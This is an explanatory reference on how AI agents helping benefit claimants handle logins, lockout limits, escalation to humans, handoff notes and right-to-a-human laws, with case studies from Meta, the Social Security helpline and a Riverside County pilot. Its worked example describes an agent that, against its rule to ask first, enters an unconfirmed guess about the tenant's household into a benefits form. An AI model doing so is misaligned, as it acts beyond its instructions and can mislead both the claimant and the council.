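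Benefits offices have less guidance on AI agents. Propel reports that American states lack specifics on where agents fit in, although the federal government encourages states to use AI. A White House policy framework of March 2026 tells states not to "unduly burden" people who use AI for lawful activities, but that general principle doesn't clearly entitle an agent to sign in with a claimant's password. California's BenefitsCal website can already record that someone had help with an application. Both state websites let the agents in Propel's test begin an application.

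NIST requires services to accept password managers and autofill, so software that enters passwords isn't forbidden in itself. But a password manager normally fills in the password when the user signs in, whereas an agent may sign in while the user is asleep. Institutions' terms differ, so an agent should check them, or ask, before using the user's password.

### Before the agent signs in

The safest approach is delegated access, in which the institution gives the agent or its operator separate, limited access and the user doesn't share her password.

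The EU regulation has a working example for bank accounts. A licensed account information provider can show a customer her balance and the last 90 days of payments. After she completes strong authentication once, the provider can fetch this information for 180 days before she has to repeat it. The bank may demand authentication sooner if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorised access, but it must document its reasons and justify them to the regulator on request. The exemption from repeated authentication does not cover moving money. A small charity would probably have to work through a company that already has a licence.

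Benefits offices rarely offer anything so technical. They usually delegate access through a signed note, a helper's own login or a formal mandate. Sometimes nobody needs access. The tenant's bank statements are in her drawer, so the adviser can photocopy them without anyone signing in to her bank.

If the agent has to log in, it should first find out how the user would get back in after a block. It can ask the user which phone number and email address the institution holds, and check that she can open messages sent to both. It shouldn't press "forgot password" to find out, because that may cancel a password that works. The email address on the tenant's council account belongs to her nephew, so the agent would need to know that he still uses it and will answer this week. If he won't, the agent should use the telephone or the post instead of the website.

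### A budget of attempts

Suppose a bank blocks an account after five consecutive failed logins. An agent that stops after two failures leaves the user three attempts. Suppose also that the user, or a helper, knows the right password but mistypes it one time in three (an invented figure), and that each attempt is independent.

| Failures by the agent | Attempts left for the user | Chance that she is blocked |
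|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 11.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 33.3% |

Each further failure by the agent triples her risk, and the agent's next attempt is less likely to succeed. If the first attempt fails because the agent misheard a letter, it can check the spelling with the user and try again. After a second failure it has no new information, because the bank won't reveal what was wrong, so a third attempt would be a guess.

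A more general rule is to reserve three sign-in attempts for people and let the agent use the rest, up to two. If the institution blocks accounts after three failures, the agent gets none and the user has to sign in. If the agent doesn't know the limit, it should ask. If it can't find out, it should make at most one attempt, and preferably none if a block would stop a payment.

Earlier failed logins also count toward a lockout. If the tenant's nephew tried two old passwords last week, those failures may still be on record, which would leave the agent three attempts under a limit of five. The agent should therefore ask who else has tried to log in. It should also count wrong security codes as failed attempts.

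The budget applies to the account, so a new session or a second agent doesn't get two more attempts. As with other repeated actions, a program outside the model should keep the count. The budget also shouldn't reset when a temporary block ends, because the provider may make the next block permanent. The warning before a permanent block may go to an address the user can't access.

The same budget is sensible for an American federal website, even though NIST allows up to 100 failed attempts. The agency may have set a much lower limit, and an agent in a retry loop could reach even 100 within minutes. Some services make users wait longer after each failure, from 30 seconds to an hour, which slows a loop but also delays the user.

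### While the agent is signed in

The agent should collect the user's answers and scanned documents before it opens the form, so that it can finish within a short session without having to call the user partway through. It should save after each page and keep its own copy of the answers, since a website may delete an unfinished draft. NIST advises services to warn inactive users about two minutes before signing them out. When the agent sees the warning, it should save and sign out. Clicking every few minutes to keep an unattended session open would defeat the purpose of the time limit.

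During a task, the agent should leave recovery details as they are, even if a website prompts it to confirm that a phone number is current. NIST requires services to notify the user whenever someone recovers her account. If the agent has replaced her address with its own, the notice will go to the agent instead. The nephew's email address does need to be replaced, but the tenant and the adviser can do that together after the review. They should keep the old address until a verification code has reached the new one.

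An agent should hand over to the user when an institution checks her identity. NIST asks for "authentication intent", meaning that the user responds explicitly to each login request, so that software can't use her credentials without her knowledge. An agent that answers for her removes this protection, even if every answer is right. The agent should also hand over when a site tests whether the visitor is human.

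Some companies have built similar stops into their agents. In Propel's test, ChatGPT paused to ask whether the tester wanted to sign in. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse bank transfers (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025, *The Next Wave Arrives*).

The tenant can pass an identity check by phone. The agent waits in the council's queue and connects her when a clerk answers. She gives her name and date of birth and confirms that the agent may discuss the review. Some banks recognise callers by their voice, so the user has to speak to them herself. NIST forbids the services it covers from using voice comparison to authenticate users.

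If an account locks anyway, the agent should stop all attempts to get in, record the time and the exact message, and tell the user. It should also contact the claims office about the deadline, because the people who unlock accounts may have no authority over claims.

### Partial steps that protect a claim

An agent that should escalate doesn't have to drop everything while it waits. It can first take a step that preserves the user's position.

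SNAP is the clearest example. Propel explains that the minimal application (name, address and signature) sets the filing date and starts the state's 30-day deadline for a decision. The later in the month a household applies, the less SNAP pays for that first month. A household that qualifies for $300 a month receives about $280 for the first month if it files on the 3rd. If the agent stops on the 3rd without filing and the adviser is free only on the 17th, the household receives about $140. The agent is right to bring in the adviser, but not filing the minimal application first costs the household about $140.

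The user still has to sign, so filing requires a short conversation with her. The office will then ask for an interview and documents, and it can refuse the claim if she doesn't provide them. The agent should therefore file only if a person can take over in time, and only after checking that she has no open claim.

The agents in Propel's test went past this point. Both websites offered the short application, but the agents followed the sites' advice to continue with the full form. The testers had told them not to submit, so the test doesn't show what they would have done with permission. But neither agent finished the full form within an hour without help, and a real applicant would have had no filing date after that hour.

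Other benefits have similar protective steps. In Britain, Attendance Allowance helps older people with the costs of disability. If someone phones for a claim form and returns it within six weeks, the claim can count from the day of the call.

The tenant already has a claim, so she needs more time rather than an earlier date. If she has given the agent standing instructions, it can ask the council for an extension and send the undisputed papers. It should leave the question about her grandson open and tell the council that an answer will follow.

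A protective step also changes the escalation threshold. If the council grants another fortnight on the ninth day, waiting for the adviser again does little harm, and the threshold rises from 0.35 back to 0.80. The agent can then hand over a case that it would otherwise have had to act on while unsure.

Suitable steps preserve a date or a right, rely only on facts the user has confirmed, and leave her free to correct or add to them later. Withdrawing a claim or changing a bank account fails this test, even if it seems helpful when time is short.

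### Fraud prevention and access

Institutions have good reasons to block automated logins. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security research body, describes the threat in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* It reports that Britain's fraud reporting service recorded a 370% increase in 2025–26 in reports that said AI had helped enable the fraud. The percentage doesn't show how many reports there were, and some of the rise may come from people recognising AI more often. RUSI also points out that fraudsters may no longer need to fool the customer if they can fool her agent.

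A bank can see what an agent spent but may be unable to tell afterwards whether the customer authorised it. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a conference discussion of this problem. The bank may also have to pay, because providers without proper fraud prevention will have to cover customers' losses, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*.

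NIST similarly judges that leaving a compromised credential active usually does more harm than cancelling a credential by mistake. That may be true across millions of accounts, but it is less convincing for a claimant who needs three weeks to recover an account and has ten days to reply to a letter. The institution pays for much of the fraud it misses, while the user bears most of the harm from a mistaken block.

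According to Albu, the FCA accepts that agents can widen access to financial tools, and Quick and colleagues call for better ways to tell legitimate agents from criminals. Shared passwords make it almost impossible to tell them apart, because a charity's agent and a thief would enter the same password. With delegated access, the institution can see who is acting, limit what the agent does and cut it off without locking out the user.

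Blocking shared passwords is reasonable when the user can set up delegated access instead. If delegated access requires a smartphone app, the block mostly affects people who can't use one, and some of them will keep sharing passwords without telling anyone.

Delegation has risks too, since a relative could pressure the tenant into agreeing to it, or a fraudster could later mislead the agent. Narrow permissions reduce both risks. The council could post her a letter and let her confirm the arrangement by telephone. The charity's agent could then read the deadline and upload papers until the review ends, but could not change her address, bank details or claim.

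## Which person should take over, and can the agent reach one?

Once the agent has decided to escalate, it has to find someone who can supply what is missing. The tenant's nephew can open the council account, because it is registered to his email address, but he doesn't know how the council treats lodgers. A council clerk knows that, but doesn't know whether the grandson has moved in. Either might be glad to help, but the agent could still lose two days before the deadline without getting what it needs.

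### Five possible recipients

The provider in this table is the company or charity that runs the agent.

| Recipient | Authority | Knowledge | Availability | Privacy risk | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Full, while she has mental capacity | Her own facts and wishes, seldom the rules | Usually the same day, by phone | Low, unless someone overhears | None, though she may agree just to end the matter |
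| Relative or friend | Only what she or a formal mandate gives them | The household, seldom the rules | Evenings and weekends, unpredictably | They may learn about savings or illness that she keeps private | They may live with her, owe her money or expect to inherit |
| Professional caseworker | Usually needs her written consent | The rules and the local office | Office hours, often with a waiting list | Another organisation keeps a file on her | Caseload, targets, or funding from the institution |
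| Institution's staff | Can change the record, but can't make her declaration | Her file and the rules, not her home life | Opening hours, after a queue | What she tells them may go on her file | Pressure to keep calls short or payments low |
| Provider's staff | Only what she has allowed the provider to do | The agent and what it did | Possibly day and night | Strangers see her calls and papers | The provider wants finished tasks and may be at fault |

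The person who knows the most about a case may not have the authority to handle it. A clerk may tell a daughter who has managed her mother's paperwork for years that he can't discuss the claim with her. In the United States, even a power of attorney doesn't let her manage her mother's Social Security payments. The Social Security Administration (SSA) has to appoint her as a "representative payee" first.

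Conflicts of interest are harder for an agent to see. A relative with free time and the user's bank card is the easiest person to reach, but occasionally the wrong person to take over. The agent can't judge this from a contact list, so it should ask the user privately, before anything goes wrong, whom it may contact about what. The tenant might let it contact her nephew about the website password but nobody in the family about her savings.

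Only the institution's staff can lift a block or extend a deadline, but they don't work for the user. A clerk who hears about the grandson may have to record him as living in the flat. The tenant has to report a real change in her household, but she should understand what she is reporting before the agent connects her to the clerk.

In the tenant's case, the charity that runs the agent also employs the benefits adviser, so the adviser is easy to reach. But if the agent caused a missed deadline, the adviser would have to help the tenant complain about the charity, and the tenant might be better off with an adviser from elsewhere.

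### An order that depends on the problem

Who should take over depends on what the agent lacks, so no single order suits every case. Only the user can provide facts about herself and make her own choices. A caseworker should answer questions about how a rule applies, and the institution's staff should handle changes to a record. A relative is often the best person for practical help, such as finding a letter or driving the user somewhere. The agent provider's staff can fix the agent or make a call that an institution won't take from a machine.

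The table is a proposal based on these matches. It assumes the user can make the decision herself. If she can't, the holder of a formal mandate takes her place.

| Order | Disputed bank payment | Benefit deadline | Medical appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | User | User |
| 2 | Bank's fraud team | Caseworker | Clinic's staff |
| 3 | Caseworker, if the bank refuses a refund | Office's staff | Relative or friend who would travel with her |
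| 4 | Relative or friend she has named | Relative or friend she has named | Provider's staff, if the clinic hangs up on the agent |
| 5 | Provider's staff, for the agent's records | Provider's staff | Caseworker |

With a **disputed bank payment**, the user can often say within a minute whether she made it. If she didn't, she needs to contact the bank's fraud team quickly and pass its identity check. In Britain she can dial 159, which connects callers to most of the large banks, so she doesn't have to trust a number in a text message. In the United States, her maximum liability for a stolen card can rise from $50 to $500 if she waits more than two business days after learning of the theft. The agent therefore shouldn't turn first to a caseworker with a two-week waiting list, even an expert one.

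The agent shouldn't tell relatives about the payment before speaking to the user, because one of them may have made it. If the agent itself made the payment, the provider's staff have the best evidence but also a reason to argue that the user approved it. They should give her the records, and she or a caseworker should deal with the bank.

For a benefit deadline, the agent should go first to the tenant for the facts about her grandson, then to the adviser, who can work out what they mean for her claim. The council's staff come third because they can grant more time but can't give her independent advice. On the ninth day, the adviser is away, so the agent should ring the council first, since an extension would give the adviser time to help after returning. The nephew is low on the list because the tenant can post her papers without the password.

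Arranging a **medical appointment** needs less expertise. The user knows which days she can manage, and the receptionist can see the diary. If the user's daughter drives her, the daughter may also have to agree, but she needs to know only the time and place, not the reason for the visit.

This order doesn't apply if the user mentions chest pain while asking to move her appointment. The agent should tell her to call the emergency number at once, because neither Grok Bot nor Google's agents are meant for emergencies. If she can't make the call, the agent should alert the nearest person who can.

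### Meta's human callers

In September 2026, Meta tried having its own staff take over from its AI agent, Muse. *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters story published by KSL, and *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026), in 404 Media, both draw on internal company posts.

A few days after Muse's calling feature began reaching the public, Meta told employees that it had added a "human agent layer". Muse could now pass a request to a trained contractor, who placed the call and dealt with the business. The user then got a transcript and a summary. Meta switched this on for half its employees, who could join a group to opt out. The requests were the usual errands, such as booking haircuts, checking stock and collecting quotes. At least one was more personal: an employee had asked Muse to negotiate his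 internet and cable bill. Koebler couldn't establish how often Muse passed calls to contractors, or what determined which calls it passed on.

Meta did this because some institutions refused to talk to the agent. One employee reported that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard an AI. A vice-president wrote that in some tests human callers could raise the success rate to 95–98%, from an unspecified "lower percentage" for the AI.

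The announcement told employees that a person might place their calls, but according to one employee, a tester learned only after the call that the caller had been human, and was worried about information shared on the assumption that only an AI would handle it. Other employees feared that a single bug could expose private details to a call centre. Meta replied that the contractors had received extensive training in data safety, and an employee answered that training isn't a security mechanism. One employee asked Meta to make human calling optional for users if it had to launch it at all. The man with the cable bill learned from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference during the call.

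The vice-president apologised to him, admitted that starting the test without proper disclosures "was a miss", and said that Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. The contractor would not work on Meta's projects again. A Meta spokesman nevertheless described employees' response as "overwhelmingly positive" and promised proper disclosures before any release but, as Stanciuc points out, didn't say what Meta would disclose or to whom. Meta doesn't appear to have brought back the human callers.

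Other automated services have relied on hidden workers. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026) describes Nate, a shopping app whose supposedly automatic purchases were often made by call-centre staff in the Philippines and Romania. Facebook's assistant M, tested from 2015, relied on people for about 70% of its tasks.

The success rates suggest that the provider's staff are useful when an institution objects to the caller being a machine. They are little evidence of how staff would do in harder cases, because a contractor who can book a haircut knows no more than the agent about Housing Benefit, and a council would refuse to discuss the claim with either. Bringing in a contractor also discloses the user's data to another person, so the provider should get the user's permission before the call and tell her which details the contractor will see.

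### California's 15-minute rule

The institution's staff appear near the top of all three lists, but the agent can reach them only if it gets past the institution's bot. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that a Californian law will require large companies to offer a way to reach a human from 1 January 2027.

GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the statute, which the governor approved on 28 September. The law covers private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. It defines a customer as a natural person whose account address is in California. It applies only to paid services and excludes those that have a free option with a chance to upgrade.

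During business hours, a covered company must let customers ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. It satisfies this duty if its system responds to commonly understood commands, menu choices or spoken requests. It must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes of the request
- give her a specific time, within one business day, at which a person will call or connect with her

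After she reaches someone, the company must try not to make her wait more than 15 minutes at a stretch, or more than an hour altogether. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail messages. The company may not present its chatbot as human.

A first violation can cost up to $5,000, and each later one up to $10,000. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer whose callback never comes can complain but can't sue under it. A company also meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply, so a single afternoon of long waits probably wouldn't be enough to show a violation.

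Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), which keeps each version of the bill, shows that it first required access to a person within five minutes and a formal complaint process for customers who couldn't reach one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) lists a communications workers' union as the sponsor and the California Bankers Association among the opponents. InternetWorks, another opponent, objected that the bill treated free apps and paid subscriptions alike. The final text exempts many free services.

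Hospitals are exempt too, including when they schedule appointments, send bills or handle insurance. A large chain of clinics without a hospital licence could still fall under the law. Banks have no general exemption, but it is less clear whether an account without a monthly fee counts as a paid service.

### Reaching staff and getting a decision reviewed

The right to speak to an employee is different from the right to have a person reconsider a decision. A clerk may answer in two minutes but only be able to read out the automated decision, while a reviewer can overturn it without ever speaking to the user. The tenant needs the right to speak to an employee so she can ask for more time, and the right to have a person reconsider the decision if the council stops her payments automatically.

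American proposals mostly concern whether customers can reach staff. On 20 October 2026, New York City proposed a rule that would require companies to disclose automated customer service and let customers talk to a person. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rule would also require help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and forbid systems that keep returning people to menus that don't answer their question. The tenant's looping call in an earlier section would be a clear example of such a system. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 from the third violation. The city scheduled a hearing for 19 November and planned a transition period after the rule takes effect.

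The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would require larger companies to connect callers to a person within five minutes of the start of the call. These companies would also have to give customers a written record of each complaint with an identification key, which would help an agent prove that it had made a request. A company that knowingly failed to comply could pay up to $50,000 a day.

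Other New York bills cover public bodies. *Assembly Bill A10796* (New York State Senate, 2026) would stop state agencies from relying entirely on automated answering during office hours. Another bill would require agencies to offer a live representative before any other menu option (BillTrack50, 2025). A committee held an Assembly bill on live representatives on 5 May 2026 (FastDemocracy, *A 8762*, 2025). A similar Senate bill received 22 votes in favour and none against, but was back in committee by 2026 (FastDemocracy, *S 1121*, 2025).

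Spain's customer service law of December 2025 forbids large companies and providers of basic services, such as energy and water, from relying on answering machines alone. When callers ask for a person, companies should generally answer 95% of the requests within three minutes. The law gave companies a year to adapt.

Consumers in the European Union have a narrower right to reach staff. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let them ask for a person when the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. They can ask before entering the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

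The main right to review comes from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects. If a company relies on consent or a contract to make such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result. If a national law authorises the decision, as it may with benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

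Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions but keeps the right to human intervention for significant ones. People in Britain have no general right to reach a human by phone. The Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to give customers support that meets their needs, but sets no fixed time limit. A Housing Benefit claimant can ask the council to reconsider a decision and can appeal to an independent tribunal, whether or not a computer was involved.

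| Place | Right to reach staff | Right to human review | Does it cover public agencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 minutes or an appointment, from January 2027 | Not in this law | No |
| New York City | Proposed option of a person | Not in the proposal | No, companies only |
| New York State | Proposed five-minute limit for larger companies | Not in these bills | Separate bills would cover state agencies |
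| Spain | Three-minute target for most requests | Through EU law | The customer service law doesn't reach benefits offices |
| European Union | For financial services sold at a distance | For serious, fully automated decisions | The right to review does, with national variations |
| United Kingdom | No general right | For significant, fully automated decisions | The right to review does |

The gap is widest for the people this reference covers. AB 1609 will give someone in Los Angeles the right to ask for a person about an unpaid cable bill, but not about benefits that have stopped.

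### Can an agent use these rights for the user?

AB 1609 doesn't mention software that calls on a customer's behalf. The customer has to be a natural person, so the agent has no right of its own. A request the agent makes with the customer's permission could still count as the customer's request, and the law lets customers make it by an ordinary spoken command. A company could reply that it has no proof of that permission, or connect the call and then refuse to discuss the account. The law isn't in force yet, so nobody has tested this.

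The safest approach is for the user to make the request herself, if she can, with the agent connecting her as it would for an identity check. If she can't join, the agent should say it is an AI, give her name, and ask what proof of permission the company needs. Pretending to be her might get a quicker answer, but it could give the company grounds to block her account.

Companies can satisfy the law with a callback, which could cause trouble for agents that call from temporary numbers. If nobody answers the callback, the company may still have complied. The agent should therefore leave a number where it or the user can answer at the agreed time. The law also exempts lines meant solely for communication between businesses, including with charities and government bodies. A company that moved charities' agents to such a line could argue that the 15-minute rule no longer applied to them.

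Rights to review suit an agent better because the user can usually exercise them in writing. The agent can check the deadline, draft the request and send it once the user has approved it. But it shouldn't ask for a review when a phone call would do, because a formal review can take weeks and the tenant needs her extension this week.

### The Social Security phone bot

None of the American rules above covers the SSA, the federal agency that pays retirement and disability benefits. The agency put an AI bot on its national helpline in April 2025. *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, from AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes what happened to callers that year.

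The bot opens by asking how it can help, and callers with a complicated problem can try to bypass it by saying "agent". AARP called about 25 times, in what it admits was not a scientific test. The bot sometimes couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. It also confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, which is for people on low incomes. When AARP asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot recommended the website. When asked again, it recommended the online application and mentioned that some callers could say "agent".

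A legal aid organisation in Philadelphia reported similar trouble. One client asked whether the SSA had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, and the bot responded with information about railway pensions and domestic partnerships. It disconnected other clients after wrongly registering their questions as answered. Kristen Dama, a lawyer there, said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, but many clients with mental health or cognitive problems needed a trained person to help them explain what they wanted.

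The SSA considers the bot a success. In September 2025, automated self-service handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls, nearly a third. That count doesn't show how many callers got what they needed. The agency also reported that the average time to answer fell from 30 minutes in January to seven in September. Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, objects that this average leaves out the wait for a callback, which about three-quarters of callers choose. Figures the SSA gave a senator's office show much longer waits.

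| | Average over 11 months | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| On hold | Nearly an hour | About 22 minutes |
| Waiting for a callback | Nearly two hours | 1 hour 4 minutes |

The improvement in August coincided with a transfer of about 1,000 staff from local offices to the helpline, so the bot may have contributed little to it. These figures are more than a year old, and both the bot and the waits may have changed.

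Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote part of Alaska, had to give the SSA new bank details in 2025. She repeatedly rang her local office and the national line without reaching a person, and she says the callback she requested never came. The website didn't recognise her middle initial and locked her out after several attempts. Her old bank account was closed and the SSA had paused her payments. The nearest suitable office was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. The office of one of Alaska's senators eventually got the problem fixed.

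An agent could have saved Taylor many hours on hold, noticed the missed callback and rung again. It could not have lifted the lockout or supplied the missing staff, and repeatedly trying her login would have made things worse. The senator's office succeeded because it could get the agency's attention from outside. An agent should know about such routes, which in Britain include a local councillor or MP, and suggest them once the normal ones have failed. The user has to agree, because the politician's staff will see the user's details.

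For a problem like Taylor's, a user's agent should say "agent" at the first prompt to reach a person. If every agent did this for every question, though, people who make their own calls would wait longer. For simple facts, such as opening hours, the agent should use the bot or the website instead.

### When nobody answers

An agent can lower the risk of reaching nobody by contacting several people in turn. Suppose, using invented figures, that the adviser has a 70% chance of replying in time, the council's staff 50% and the nephew 40%. If these chances are independent, there is a 9% chance that none of them replies in time, compared with 30% for the adviser alone. But they are often not independent. Over Christmas, for example, the charity and the council both close, and the nephew may be travelling.

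The agent should therefore ask on the first day when each person will be away, and give each one a deadline to reply before it tries the next. It shouldn't tell the next person more than they were already allowed to know just because someone else didn't reply. If the adviser doesn't answer, the agent may tell the nephew only that the tenant needs help with a letter.

Suppose it is now the eighth day. The adviser is ill, the council's bot has promised two callbacks that never came, and the nephew isn't picking up. The agent should take these steps:

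1. **Protect the claim.** It asks the council in writing for more time, sends the papers that the tenant has already approved, and keeps proof of both.
2. **Change the channel.** If the phone line fails, it looks for a public counter, a postal address or another advice service. The tenant can't use the website, but she may be able to take her bank statements to the council's office and get a receipt.
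3. **Tell her plainly.** It rings her to say that nobody has agreed to an extension, what is still missing and when the deadline falls. A message that someone is looking into it would be false, and might stop her from asking a neighbour for a lift.
4. **Keep trying at set times.** It calls when the council opens, not every ten minutes through the night, and stops once a person has confirmed that they have taken over.
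5. **Record each attempt.** Dates, times and reference numbers may help her later to explain a late reply or support an appeal.

If none of this works by the last day, the agent may do what the tenant has already allowed, provided she can correct it later. It may not go beyond that just because no one else has answered. If she is at home, she can make the remaining decisions herself, so the agent should make its last call to her rather than to the council's bot.

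The tenant may then send an incomplete reply on time, but the council could still suspend her payments. If it does, the agent should treat the letter as starting a new deadline and find a caseworker who can challenge the decision.

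## What makes a handoff work?

A handoff works if the recipient can take the next step without repeating the agent's work or inheriting its mistakes. Sending the whole transcript rarely achieves this. An adviser with thirty clients won't read a long exchange with the council's bot, and so could miss an important detail, such as a passing remark about a grandson.

### What the recipient needs to know

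| The handoff should include | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The user's goal | The recipient completes the form, but the rent goes unpaid. |
| What the agent has done and submitted | The council receives a second, different reply. |
| What failed | The recipient tries the same phone menu again. |
| The deadline | The case waits behind less urgent ones. |
| Reference numbers | The clerk can't find the earlier call. |
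| Unverified guesses | A guess reaches the council as a fact. |
| Permissions | The recipient discusses the user's savings with her nephew. |
| The next step | The recipient reads the note, files it and waits. |

The deadline and next step should come first, because a busy reader may stop early. The agent should also separate what it has done from what it has submitted, since a completed draft is easy to mistake for a form the council already has. It should list any failed logins under failures, because they use up attempts the recipient may need.

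In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), who work for the company Brightbeam AI, propose a common format for this information. It would send a handoff as a structured record instead of a chat message, and would distinguish an agent that has declined to decide from one that has timed out. The recipient can retry after a timeout, but a person has to make the decision after a refusal. The format is still a draft, and a well-structured record can still contain a wrong answer.

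### A note for the tenant's adviser

Suppose the council's letter reached the tenant on Monday 1 March and gives her until Thursday 11 March. The agent has drafted the review form and, against the rule that it should ask her first, has entered that nobody else lives in the flat. That afternoon it sends the charity's adviser this note:

> **Housing Benefit review, ref. HB 40718. Reply due Thursday 11 March.**  
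> **Next step:** Ring the tenant on Tuesday at 2pm. She is expecting the call. Ask when her grandson came to stay and whether he has another home.  
> **Goal:** Keep her rent covered. The council wants proof of her rent, pension and savings.  
> **Guess to check:** The draft form says nobody else lives in the flat. The agent assumed this because the council's letter names only her, and she has not confirmed it.  
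> **Done:** The agent drafted the attached form. The council has received nothing yet.  
> **Failed:** The agent called on Monday to ask for more time, but the bot kept returning to the main menu. The deadline has not been extended.  
> **Permissions:** She agreed to share all of this with you. The charity may ask for more time and send her tenancy agreement, pension letter and latest bank statements. Ask her before mentioning her grandson to the council. Do not discuss her savings with her nephew.

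A worse note would be easier to read:

> The reply to her Housing Benefit review (ref. HB 40718) is due on Thursday 11 March. The completed form is attached. Could you please copy her bank statements, get her signature and send everything to the council?

Everything in the second note is true, but it gives the adviser no reason to ask about the household. The tenant may sign a form that contains a guess because she trusts the adviser and the adviser trusts the form. If the grandson counts as living there, the council may pay too much and later ask for the money back.

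### Live transfers and messages left for later

In a live transfer, the agent and the recipient are on the line together, often with the user. The recipient can ask questions, and the user can correct the agent. This works well for identity checks, or when a clerk has answered after a long wait. The agent should explain within about twenty seconds who is calling, what the user needs and the deadline. It should stay on the line until the recipient has accepted the task, and take a name and number in case the call drops. It should then send a short written note, because people forget details they have only heard.

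A message left for later has to make sense by itself. The recipient may read it the next day, after the facts have changed, so it should include the time it was written. The agent should also ask the recipient to accept the task by a set time. Until somebody accepts it, the agent still has the task, and an automatic "out of office" reply doesn't count as acceptance.

Sometimes the agent needs only one answer and can handle the rest of the task itself. Shahid and colleagues' format has a "whisper" for this, a narrow question with a deadline and a default if nobody replies. The default has to be safe. For the tenant, asking the council for more time would be a reasonable default, but assuming the grandson is a visitor would not.

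### Handing over without a screen

The recipient may be the tenant herself or a neighbour who has offered to take her papers to the council. On the phone, the agent should start with what the person has to do and by when, then give the reason. It should make one request at a time, read reference numbers slowly and wait while the person writes them down. It shouldn't leave details of savings or benefits on voicemail, because someone else may hear them.

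A text message works well as a reminder of a conversation. This one fits within the usual 160 characters:

> Ann from the charity will ring on Tuesday at 2pm about the council letter. Please have your bank statements ready. The deadline is Thursday 11 March.

Fraudsters send similar texts, so the agent should tell the tenant by phone to expect this one. The text shouldn't contain a link or ask her to reply with personal details. If she has doubts, she can ring the charity on the number she already uses.

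Paper is slower, but it is easier to keep and to show to someone else. If the neighbour goes to the council's office, a single page in large print could list the reference number, the deadline, the documents in the envelope and the charity's telephone number, and end with a reminder to ask for a dated receipt. The neighbour doesn't need to know how much the tenant has saved, so the bank statements should go in a sealed envelope. The adviser should bring the page or have someone print it locally, because posting it could use up two or three of the ten days left to reply.

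### The Riverside County pilot

Nava, an American company that builds digital services for governments, has tested an agent that hands its work to caseworkers. It developed the agent with the nonprofit Amplifi and the Children and Families Commission of Riverside County, California. Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025) reports that Google provided $1.5 million and that the partners found frontline staff spent about half their time navigating benefit applications.

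The caseworker gives the agent a client's name and the address of an application website. The agent looks up the client in the county's records, fills in the form and lists the fields it couldn't complete. The caseworker then corrects the form and submits it. Nava could have let the agent submit applications, but left that step to the caseworker and the client. It also barred the agent from deciding whether anyone is eligible.

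Nava Labs' *Form-Filling Assistant* describes a four-month pilot with 20 public-facing staff, from February to June 2026. About a dozen of them were using the agent in March, during the second phase, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery*. That month, Nava Labs (2026) reported that tests with real families confirmed the tool's value but also showed that changes were needed to support trust between caseworkers and clients. Nava Labs (2026) scheduled a webinar on the results for 27 August.

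Nava's written accounts of the pilot don't give figures for time saved, mistakes or completed applications. Caseworkers reported significant time savings in usability tests of the prototype, but this is weak evidence about daily use. The more useful results are about when the agent should involve a caseworker.

Nava Labs' *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers* describes an agent that scans a form before filling it in and asks the caseworker for all the information it expects to be missing. The caseworker can answer each question or skip it for now. Route Fifty points out that the client can then start looking for a missing medical record straight away.

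While filling in the form, the agent pauses only when it is missing information it shouldn't guess, such as income or a Social Security number. For example, it asks whether the client's employment changed in the last year. When the form is full, the caseworker reviews a summary of the answers before submitting them.

The caseworker can also step in without waiting for a question. "Stop" pauses the agent immediately so she can give it new instructions or edit the form herself. "Take control" lets her operate the agent's browser, and when she returns control, the agent continues with her changes. Caseworkers told Nava they were more comfortable letting the agent work alone because they could always step in. The remote browser has a ten-minute idle limit, so a caseworker who stops for a long conversation with a client could lose the page.

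### Why more approvals can mean less checking

Nava promises on its software page that the caseworker approves every step, but in its design advice it warns against asking for approval that often. Too many requests lead to "rubber stamping", where a tired caseworker accepts whatever the agent suggests. Caseworkers also told Nava they wouldn't want a tool that added redundant input and review. Nava didn't measure how often anyone rubber-stamped an answer, so its advice doesn't establish how many requests are too many.

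Nava's early versions showed the agent's running commentary, which confused caseworkers more than it reassured them. Nava moved the commentary into a panel that stays closed until the caseworker opens it. It also rewrites the agent's messages to make clear whose turn it is. "Ready for your review" replaced "Done", which could have suggested that nothing was left to check.

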